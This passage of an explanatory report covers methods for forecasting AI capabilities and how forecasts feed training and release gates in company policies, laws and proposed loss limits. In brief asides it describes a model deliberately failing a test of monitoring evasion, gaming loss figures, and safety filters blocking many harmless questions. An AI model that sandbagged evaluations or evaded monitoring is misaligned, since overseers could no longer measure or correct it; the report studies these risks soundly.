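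False alarms can also do serious harm. If hospitals had followed Hinton's advice in 2016, they would now have too few radiologists. A developer that repeatedly delays harmless models loses money, and its staff may stop trusting the warnings. These harms lower k. For an ability that could do only modest harm, k might be close to 1, and the central estimate would be a sensible date to use. For an ability that could cause a catastrophe, k would be very large, and the developer would have to pay close attention to the earliest plausible dates.

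Downward surprises can also be dangerous when they concern a safeguard. Steinhardt's 2021 contest included a question about how well image classifiers would resist pictures altered to fool them. Progress was somewhat slower than the forecasters expected, while models' mathematical ability grew far faster than forecast that same year. A developer relying on both forecasts would have faced a model that was more capable and had weaker defences than it had planned for.

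## Methods for forecasting abilities before and during training

Most of those forecasts came from people's judgement. Researchers can also calculate forecasts, using smaller models, other developers' models or past trends before training, and measurements of the model itself during training.

### Extrapolating from small runs

The best-known calculated forecast is in OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). A run as large as GPT-4's left no room for extensive trial and error, so OpenAI designed training methods that behaved predictably at different sizes. It trained smaller models in the same way, with 1,000 to 10,000 times less compute, and fitted a curve to their losses on its own code:

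L(C) = aC^b + c

C is compute, b is negative, and c is the loss that no amount of compute would remove. OpenAI made its forecast shortly after GPT-4's training began, without using any results from that run, and the forecast was very accurate.

OpenAI also forecast part of HumanEval, a test in which models write short Python programs. It found that the average logarithm of the pass rate followed a similar curve:

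−average of log(pass rate) = αC^(−k)

To forecast GPT-4's performance on the HumanEval coding problems, OpenAI left out the 15 hardest and sorted the rest into six groups by how well smaller models did on them. The forecasts were close for every group except the easiest, on which GPT-4 did worse than expected.

This formula works only if the small models sometimes pass, because otherwise there is nothing to extrapolate. Suppose a model with a ten-thousandth of the final compute passes 1% of the time, and one with a thousandth passes 10%. The negative logarithm (base 10) of the pass rate has halved from 2 to 1. If it keeps halving with every tenfold increase in compute, it will be 0.125 for the full model, which is a pass rate of 75%. But if the smallest model's true pass rate is 2%, the same calculation gives about 63%.

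Trends can also reverse. In a task called Hindsight Neglect, a model judges whether someone was right to take a bet. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that in all the examples in the prompt, good bets win and bad bets lose. The final question breaks this pattern. For example, a woman accepts a 90% chance of losing $100 and a 10% chance of winning $20, and she wins. The right answer is that she shouldn't have taken the bet, because on average it loses $88. Larger models had been doing worse on this task, so a forecaster extending the trend would have expected GPT-4 to do worse still, but it did better.

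Like any scaling law, these forecasts hold for only one training recipe, and the smallest models are the hardest to tune. Lourie and colleagues found that 7.9% of the settings they tried came close to the best loss for models with 4 million weights, compared with 28.1% for models with 134 million.

### Comparing models from many developers

Few organisations can afford to train their own series of models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, used public ones instead:

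1. They collected the scores of 77 base models from 21 families on common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming.
2. They looked for combinations of scores that explained most of the differences between models. Three numbers for each model captured about 97% of the variation. The first, a measure of general ability, captured nearly 80% by itself.
3. They fitted an S-shaped curve that converts these three numbers, S, into accuracy on a new task:

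accuracy = σ(β·S + α)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in the earlier model of test performance, and β and α are constants fitted to weaker models. Within a model family, the three numbers rise linearly with the logarithm of compute, so a developer can estimate them for a model it has not yet trained.

A forecaster can use the S-shape to predict some jumps. If three models, equally spaced in ability, score 1.8%, 4.7% and 11.9%, a straight line through the last two predicts about 26% for a model two steps above the third, but the S-shaped curve predicts 50%.

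Ruan and colleagues usually fitted their curves to the 47 models with no more training compute than the smallest Llama 2, then predicted the scores of the other 30. The tasks included four that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, such as three-digit subtraction and unscrambling words. The predictions were much better than those based on compute alone, and often showed where scores would jump even when the curves were fitted only to models that did slightly better than chance. They published their curves in May 2024 and found that September that the curves predicted the scores of 20 newer models well, including Llama 3.1 with 405 billion weights. This is stronger evidence than predicting results that already exist, because nobody could have adjusted the curves to fit the new scores.

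The same approach worked for agents, which act over many steps. Ruan and colleagues predicted the scores of GPT-4 and Claude 2 on agent tasks from models that scored more than ten points lower. Programming ability was especially important in these predictions. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (2025) addressed the same problem for later agents.

The method assumes that the relationship between general scores and performance on the new task will stay the same. If a developer trains its next model specifically on hacking, the model could become much better at hacking than the method would predict from its general scores.

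Zhang and colleagues estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed at each amount of pretraining compute. These estimates can also serve as forecasts. For 10^24 operations, the estimated scores are 83% on a test of following instructions and 54% on the hardest level of the MATH benchmark.

Zhang and colleagues checked the estimates by fitting a curve to the models from one period and comparing it with models from the next. If the curve was right, 98% of the new models should have scored below it. On four of the six tests, the share was between 96% and 100%. Almost any curve that is too high would pass this check, but a second measure, which penalises such curves, was also stable on these tests. On difficult mathematics, more new models beat the curve than expected. They compared the periods only at amounts of compute that appeared in both, so their results don't show how well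 the curves would predict a model larger than any before it.

### Looking for progress while models still fail

All these forecasts require scores from models that already succeed sometimes. In 2024, Charlie Snell and colleagues proposed getting an earlier signal by fine-tuning small models on the task. Fine-tuning can bring out an ability in models too small to show it when prompted. Researchers can measure how the model size at which the ability appears changes with the amount of fine-tuning, then estimate the size at which it would appear without fine-tuning. They need training examples of the task, so they must already know which ability they are looking for.

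*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* describes another way to get a signal from models that still fail at a task. The researchers show a model an expert's solution and record how well it predicts each next token, including whether the expert's token is among the model's top five choices and how uncertain the model is. A model that can't produce the solution itself might still predict many of its tokens when given the ones before them.

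They calculated 80 such measures and combined them to rank 18 reasoning models on hard tests of mathematics, science and programming. On tests not used to choose the combination, the predicted ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the actual one, compared with 0.36 for a ranking based on loss on ordinary web text. In a separate experiment, the team used early checkpoints to predict a model's later accuracy over an 18-fold increase in compute, with roughly half the error of existing methods.

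The solutions for the ranking experiment came from three strong open-weight models, so the tasks were ones that AI could already attempt. For an ability that no model has yet, human experts would have to write the solutions. They could do this for known problems in protein design, but not for a kind of problem that nobody has thought of.

### Extending a trend over time

Outsiders often know only when a model came out and how it scored. METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, lets them plot such scores against release dates. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR measures or estimates how long human experts need for each task, runs the model six times on every task, and fits a curve to the results:

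P = σ(s(log h − log t))

P is the chance of success, t the time a person needs, and s the steepness of the curve. The time horizon is h, because the chance is exactly one half when t = h. If horizons double every d months, a model with horizon h₀ today implies a horizon of

h₀ × 2^(m/d)

after m months. From 2019 to 2025, the doubling time was about seven months. Among models released in 2024 and 2025, it was roughly half that. The table starts from Claude Opus 4.5, which had a horizon of about five hours in late November 2025, and applies both rates.

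| Date | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 3.5 months |
|---|---|---|
| February 2026 | 6.4 hours | 8.2 hours |
| End of 2026 | 18 hours | 66 hours |
| End of 2027 | 59 hours | About 700 hours |

The two forecasts are close for February 2026 but differ by a factor of 12 for the end of 2027. At 40 hours a week, 59 hours is a week and a half of work and 700 hours is about four months.

Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours in February was longer than either forecast, but its confidence interval was wide enough to include both, so it didn't show which rate was right. Cotra therefore also looked at individual tasks. Of the 19 software tasks that would take people more than eight hours, Opus 4.6 had solved 14 at least once. Cotra now guessed that horizons would pass 100 hours by the end of 2026, which implies a doubling time of three months or less.

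METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so those tasks could not have confirmed even the slower forecast for the end of the year. After adding longer tasks, METR found that exponential improvement had continued on work that a computer can check, according to Newsroom America's summary of MIT Technology Review.

### What a time horizon can predict

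The growth rate of time horizons is more certain than the horizons are. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty about how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. But if METR's human testers were unusually fast or slow, all the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3. With a doubling time of 3.5 months, an error of that size would move the forecast date for a given horizon by about four months. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had used stronger human testers for harder tasks, which could also affect the doubling time.

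Equal proportional increases in time horizon also don't always represent equal progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 models on 228 tasks. Models found tasks that take people 30 minutes hardly more difficult than tasks that take two minutes. Increasing the horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Forecasts based on a trend fitted during the easier period could predict later progress too early.

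A developer also can't learn from a time horizon which tasks its model can do. GPT-5 had a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Even with a perfect forecast of the horizon, OpenAI could not have known whether GPT-5 would always succeed at a particular dangerous task.

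METR's tasks are also tidier than most jobs. They are self-contained, and the human completion times come from people with little background knowledge of the project. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons inferred from benchmarks with figures that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These ratios are rough, because Naam converted scores on Epoch AI's capability index into time horizons, and company staff may give AI some tasks that it cannot realistically complete. But gaps this large are a good reason not to treat a forecast of METR's measure as a forecast of what AI will do in a workplace.

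### Choosing the shape of the trend

Forecasters also have to decide what kind of curve to extend. In April 2026, Epoch AI compared eight kinds, ranging from a straight line to a hyperbola, which reaches infinity on a particular date. It fitted each curve to early data, measured how well the curve predicted the following six months, then added one more data point and repeated the process. It did this for its own capability index, for the logarithm of METR's time horizon, and for indexes based on mathematics tests and on the programming benchmark WeirdML V2.

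A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for other models, was the best predictor on every index except the programming one. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. Several curves that bend upwards did nearly as well, so Epoch AI could not determine a precise growth rate. Such curves can fit past data almost equally well but give very different forecasts a few years ahead.

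No forecaster in early 2024 could have drawn the second line in the winning pair, because drawing it required knowing that reasoning models existed and having results from several of them. A trend can show how fast a new training method is improving models only after the method is in use.

### Warning signs inside a run

Developers can also look for early signs of an ability while a model is training. *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast* (Howe, 2026) tested this on the ability to continue a repeated sequence. That ability depends on an attention head that links each token to the one before it, and this head forms before the ability appears.

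Howe trained 30 small models with the same design but different random seeds on an artificial language. The ability appeared between steps 5,650 and 7,400, where a step is one adjustment of the weights. The forecasting procedure was simple:

1. Measure how strongly the early attention heads attend to the previous token.
2. Raise an alarm when this score reaches 0.10.
3. Predict that the ability will appear between 825 and 1,125 steps later.

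The alarm came a median of 975 steps before the ability appeared, or about 15% of the training run. Models in which the head formed earlier almost always gained the ability earlier (rank correlation 0.977). Training loss predicted the order equally well, but only a median of 50 steps ahead, so it mostly detected the ability as it appeared. Howe then froze the rule and applied it to new models. The ability appeared within the predicted range in all ten models of a wider design and in nine of ten trained on a different artificial language.

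To test the rule for false alarms, Howe also trained models that could not learn the ability, for example because their training text contained no repetition. The rule raised no alarms for these models. But in a language where attending to the previous token was useful for another reason, it raised a false alarm for all ten models that could not learn to continue repeated sequences. Also requiring a slight improvement in the behaviour itself removed the false alarms.

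The fixed delay also failed when the training settings changed. Halving the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment, made the delay 2.27 times as long. Howe found that a proportional rule worked better:

step at which the ability appears ≈ 1.19 × step of the alarm

An alarm at step 5,000 therefore implies that the ability will appear at about step 5,950. This rule predicted the right range for all five models in a final test with a new learning rate.

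The experiment is unusually careful, but the models had only one or two layers and the ability was very simple. The head also formed before the ability in three families of larger public models. However, researchers can't use those models to test how well the method predicts differences between runs, because developers usually trained only one model with each set-up. The method also requires a known precursor. Researchers found this precursor by studying models that could already continue repeated sequences, and nobody has identified a comparable one for writing exploits or deceiving a grader.

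### Which abilities developers can forecast

Developers can now forecast scores on many established tests of knowledge, mathematics and short programming problems. These forecasts are most reliable when weaker models already succeed sometimes, the training recipe stays similar and the next model is not too far beyond the existing data. For longer tasks that a computer can check, trends can roughly predict when models will reach a general level of ability, but they can't reliably predict which tasks a model will complete. Forecasting an ability before any model shows it is much harder, although expert solutions, fine-tuning and internal precursors have given early signals in experiments.

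A developer can therefore fail to forecast an ability that it is watching. In March 2026, Anthropic knew that Claude Opus 4.6 had written two working exploits for Firefox in several hundred attempts. Earlier models had almost no successes, so Anthropic had only one useful data point, which was as consistent with a slow rise as with a steep one. It could not have predicted Mythos Preview's success rate of about 72% from that test.

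None of these methods can forecast an ability that nobody has named, because each one forecasts something that someone has chosen to measure. Small runs and comparisons between models require a test with known answers. Proxy measures require solutions, fine-tuning requires examples, and an alarm during training requires a precursor to monitor. Forecasts of rare behaviour require someone to specify which answers count as harmful.

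Forecasting performance on a particular task from a measure of general ability still requires other models' scores on that task. Ruan and colleagues' first number explained most of the differences between models on many tests, so it can suggest that a new model will be better at many things, including some that nobody has listed. Before people began solving historical ciphers with GPT-6 Astra, a forecaster could have expected it to be better at puzzles than earlier models. Without a test of old ciphers, though, the forecaster would have had no particular reason to ask about them and could not have estimated how many the model would solve.

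## Whether forecasts can decide what is trained and released

Companies have to decide which models to train and release even though they can't forecast an ability that nobody has named. Several company policies and laws base these decisions partly on forecasts or tests. These rules allow a company to train or release a model only if the model is likely enough to stay below a dangerous level of ability.

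### The parts of a gate

A rule that uses forecasts to decide whether a model is trained or released needs a specific danger, such as helping a novice make a biological weapon, and a threshold at which the danger becomes unacceptable. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, describes one way to measure this danger. Novices simulate the core steps of an attack, some with the model's help and some without, and testers compare their success rates. The developer must also forecast its next model's result on such a test, estimate how wrong the forecast might be, and set a safety margin to allow for the error. Someone must have a duty to stop the project if the forecast is too close to the threshold.

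Suppose that a model counts as dangerous if it scores above 60 on some test, and a developer forecasts that its next model will score 40. If the forecast has a standard error (the typical size of its mistakes) of 10, the threshold is two standard errors away, and the chance of crossing it is about 2% if errors follow a bell curve. With a standard error of 20, the same forecast implies a chance of about 16%.

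The chance a developer should accept depends on the cost of each kind of mistake. If releasing a dangerous model would cost k times as much as holding back a harmless one, the developer should hold the model back when

P(the score exceeds the threshold) > 1/(1 + k).

The same formula gave the best date for having safeguards ready. Here it determines how far below the threshold a forecast has to be:

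| Cost of a miss, as a multiple of the cost of a false alarm | Highest acceptable chance of crossing | Margin with a standard error of 10 | Margin with a standard error of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 8 | 17 |
| 19 | 5% | 16 | 33 |
| 99 | 1% | 23 | 47 |
| 999 | 0.1% | 31 | 62 |

A forecast of 40 is 20 points below the threshold. With a standard error of 10, that margin is enough if a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, but not if it is 99 times as bad. With a standard error of 20, it is too small in both cases. The last margin in the table is larger than the threshold, so even a forecast of zero would be too high. A developer that forecasts badly therefore has to hold back many harmless models or accept more risk.

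The bell curve also understates the risk, because a new training recipe can make past errors irrelevant. Suppose there is a 5% chance of this, and that the model would then have a 50% chance of crossing the threshold. The overall risk in the first example rises from about 2% to nearly 5%. Earlier models almost always failed at writing exploits, so nobody could have used their results to calculate a sensible standard error for a forecast of Claude Mythos Preview's success.

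### Company policies

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, included a safety margin measured in effective compute, which counts improvements in training efficiency as well as the amount of computation. Anthropic promised to test for dangerous abilities each time effective compute grew fourfold, and also every three months to account for better fine-tuning and tools. It aimed to design tests that would raise an alarm at one-sixth of the effective compute at which a model would become dangerous. Because this sixfold margin was larger than the fourfold interval between tests, at least one test would fall within it. For example, if the alarm level were 5 units of effective compute and the danger level 30, a developer testing at 1, 4, 16 and 64 units would get its warning at 16.

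The policy required Anthropic to pause training if a model set off the alarm before the safeguards were ready. But a factor of six is not much protection against later discoveries, since many improvements in prompting and tools have raised performance on at least one test by more than a fivefold increase in training compute would.

A revision in October 2024 required a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of elicitation improvements. Version 3, from February 2026, dropped the promise to stop unilaterally if safeguards were not ready. It relies more on published reports about overall risk.

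Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), which applies this version to Mythos Preview, estimates separately how likely the model is to attempt a harmful action and how likely an attempt is to succeed. Part of the evidence was an informal forecast that the model probably wouldn't consistently pursue dangerous goals, because similar earlier models had shown no sign of doing so. Anthropic gave this argument less weight than before because Mythos Preview showed a bigger improvement in abilities than previous releases had. It concluded that the risk was "very low, but higher than for previous models", and admitted errors in its training, monitoring, evaluation and security processes.

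It makes sense to trust a forecast less after a large jump. But the conclusion is a judgement about many kinds of evidence, with no single threshold, so outsiders can't easily tell which result would have made Anthropic stop.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, first published in December 2023 and revised in April 2025, has two main capability levels. Models with "High" capability need safeguards before release, and models with "Critical" capability also need them during development. The revised version allows OpenAI to relax its requirements if another company releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards.

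Google DeepMind uses early-warning tests with alert levels set below the capability levels it considers critical. The first version of its framework, from May 2024, aimed for testing after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning progress. In 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks, but Google judged that it had not reached the critical level. The alert gave the company a reason to test more often and prepare safeguards before it had proof of danger.

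### Laws and agreements

The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses a "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10^25 operations. A company must notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching that amount or learning that it will reach it. The duty can therefore apply before training starts, but it depends on a forecast of training compute rather than of the model's abilities.

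The EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, goes further. Companies can sign it to help show that they comply with the Act. Signatories must estimate when their models will reach the next level of risk, evaluate them at set points during development, and include a safety margin when they judge whether the risk is acceptable. If it isn't, they must not proceed with development or release. This is the closest existing rule to the gate in the example, although the companies define their own risk levels.

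California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Large developers must publish a safety framework and a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own framework, but the law doesn't limit how dangerous a model can be.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quoted by Mowshowitz, said the companies had agreed to establish standards and best practices for safety. Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) reports that six companies agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

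Under these rules, a forecast of what a model will be able to do cannot stop a company from starting to train it. OpenAI's "Critical" level and the EU Code can restrict a model during development, while OpenAI's "High" level and SB 53's reports on new models apply only at release.

Lawmakers chose compute thresholds partly because compute seemed to predict ability. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) explains that regulators could track companies' chips and energy, then use scaling laws to estimate roughly what kind of model would result. These estimates become less reliable as more progress comes from better methods. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some of the most capable, would fall below California's threshold.

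### Claude Opus 4

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards than any of its earlier models. The main concern was that Opus 4 might help someone with basic technical training make a biological, chemical or nuclear weapon. Anthropic had not established that the model needed the safeguards, but said it could no longer clearly rule out the danger, which it had been able to do for previous models.

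In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon, and experts scored their plans. Participants who used Claude Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet, according to the model's system card. Anthropic had estimated that the risk would remain acceptable up to a factor of 2.8, but the groups were small, so the true factor could easily have been above that.

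Anthropic added filters that block dangerous questions about such weapons and strengthened protection against theft of the model's weights. These measures cost far less than cancelling the release would have. In the formula above, a lower-cost response raises k, so a smaller chance of danger justifies it. A developer with good safeguards ready can therefore reasonably act on weak evidence.

Nobody knows whether Opus 4 would have caused harm without the safeguards. Since Anthropic later judged that Claude Fable 5.1 probably could help with known weapons of this kind, the precaution was reasonable even if it came early. But Anthropic had identified this danger years earlier and had tests for it, so the case doesn't show that a gate could stop an unforeseen ability.

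### A common limit on pretraining loss

Pachocki's proposal of November 2026 could in principle restrain abilities that nobody has named. Developers would agree not to train models beyond certain limits, based on pretraining loss "and other measurements", until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour, such as a successor to today's method of monitoring models' written reasoning. Pachocki writes "I don't know what those capabilities will be" about the advances he expects at a loss of about 0.70, in a passage quoted in full in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but* (Davidmanheim, 2026).

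Developers can forecast loss much more accurately than they can forecast most abilities, so a limit on loss would need only a small margin for error. It would also account for gains in training efficiency. For this reason, a METR staff member who posts as Tenobrus, speaking personally in a comment that Mowshowitz quotes, called loss "directionally much better than just compute". But no one knows how dangerous a model with a loss of 0.70 would be, so a developer could predict quite precisely whether its model would cross the limit without knowing whether the limit was in the right place.

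Altman endorsed the idea. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), he and Greg Brockman also wrote that OpenAI had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost". They named no outside body to verify such pauses.

The losses of different companies' models are also hard to compare. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into many more tokens per word than OpenAI's do, which lowers the loss per token. If two models predict a file equally well but the second divides it into 25% more tokens, their losses per token might be 0.80 and 0.64, and a lower limit of 0.70 would stop only the second. Measuring the total loss on a shared text would largely solve this. OpenAI researchers replied that such adjustments were easy and that Pachocki had not yet made a specific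 proposal.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, agree that a third party could make a shared test, but they worry more about cheating. For example, a model that never produced the letter Z could be extremely capable, but its loss would be infinite on any text containing a Z, because the negative logarithm of a zero probability is infinite.

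A subtler trick would be to spread 10% of a model's probability evenly over all tokens. This would multiply the probability of each correct token by about 0.9 and add about 0.1 to the loss. A model with a loss of 0.65 would appear to have a loss of 0.75, but its most likely next token would be the same. Auditors could catch tricks like these by inspecting the training code and data, and by training the model a little further to recover what the company had hidden. They would find it harder to judge a company that had an honest reason to change its training objective or tokenizer.

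### Kaplan's objections

In Anthropic's reply, Kaplan called loss an excellent research tool but gave three drawbacks of using it as a limit, including that it leaves out what models gain from reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped the more capable o3. According to Faisal, Kaplan concluded that a model's loss indicates the least it can do but not the most.

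According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), Kaplan also warned that companies could easily make their loss look worse. The third drawback is that a limit on pretraining alone would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned models. Anthropic has thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and there is evidence that flawed ones contributed to recent incidents. This objection is serious because the limit could make models' dispositions worse while slowing the growth of their abilities.

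In addition to loss, Kaplan proposed tracking a model's overall ability after all its training, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. Outside evaluators working inside the companies would check the figures. The aim is to keep AI systems from improving their successors without human oversight.

These measures relate more directly to the dangers than loss does, but they are less precise. METR's estimate of how fast Anthropic was progressing ranged from 1.3 to 3 times the historical pace. A limit of 2 times that pace would fall inside the range, so no one could say with confidence whether Anthropic had crossed it. A model might also recognise a test of its ability to evade monitoring and deliberately fail it. And an index of overall ability can hide a jump in a single skill, just as average loss can.

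Larsen and colleagues still favour a limit on loss. They argue that the limit is incomplete but not harmful, and that companies could amend it once they had a common standard. But they warn that post-training alone may already be enough to turn today's pretrained models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then develop stronger AI despite the limit.

Larsen and colleagues also point out that companies would keep discovering better training methods while the limit was in force. If those methods made training three times as efficient each year, a company that had waited two years could make a ninefold gain as soon as the limit ended. They think the delay would probably still be worthwhile because it gives people time to prepare, but they would prefer to limit research on training methods too.

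### Slowing development without a forecast

Zach Stein-Perlman, replying to Davidmanheim, argued against any limit based on how capable a model is. He thinks it is better to restrict the compute that companies use for research, or to make them wait before using new models. Neither requires forecasting what a model will be able to do.

Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that companies log all their computing work and use a smaller share of it to improve AI's capabilities. In their example, that share falls from 66% to 20%, and 51% goes to serving customers. They estimate that good auditing could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried to cheat.

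A limit on the share of compute would weaken as a company bought more chips. Once its total compute had grown 3.3 times, 20% would be as much as 66% had been before. Someone also has to decide which work counts toward the limit. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) consider it much better to include harmless work by mistake than to leave out work that speeds up AI progress. This puts the safety margin in the definition instead of in a forecast. They decided against counting all work, partly because companies need compute for safety research.

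Dario Amodei proposes that companies wait a set number of days after training a new model that could advance the frontier before using it to develop stronger AI. This would give testers time to look for problems before the model influenced its successors. According to Faisal, Anthropic delayed pretraining its next model by six weeks in late November 2026 because of concerns about AI improving itself. Such delays also slow useful research, and a company that waits alone may fall behind its rivals.

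### Staged release, retesting and precaution

A company can also release a model to a small share of users first. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million uses, and the public would use it 100 million times a day. If the company gives access to 1% of users, there is a 95% chance of at least one dangerous answer within three days. On average there would be three in that time, compared with 300 after a full release. But this helps only if the company recognises the answer as dangerous and the first users resemble the later ones.

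Staged release delays benefits, sometimes for little reason. In February 2019, OpenAI withheld the largest version of GPT-2 because it feared people would misuse it. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse. Restricted access to Mythos Preview gave defenders time to fix flaws, but also gave a small group of organisations an advantage over everyone else.

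Retesting a released model can find abilities that depend on newer prompts and tools. If improvements in prompts and tools were worth a threefold increase in training compute every year, they would use up a sixfold buffer set at release in about 20 months. Tests every three months would give the developer several chances to notice before then. But retesting takes up experts' time, and it comes too late for an open-weight model that people have already downloaded.

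Precaution by default reverses the burden of proof, so a developer adds safeguards unless it can show that a model doesn't need them. This has few drawbacks when safeguards are inexpensive and accurate, but when most users are harmless, even a low error rate can block more harmless questions than harmful ones. Suppose people ask a model a million biology questions a day, 20 of them with harmful intent. A filter that blocks 95% of the harmful questions and 1% of the others would stop 19 harmful questions and about 10,000 harmless ones. Claude Fable 5's safeguards for biology and chemistry were broader than this hypothetical filter.
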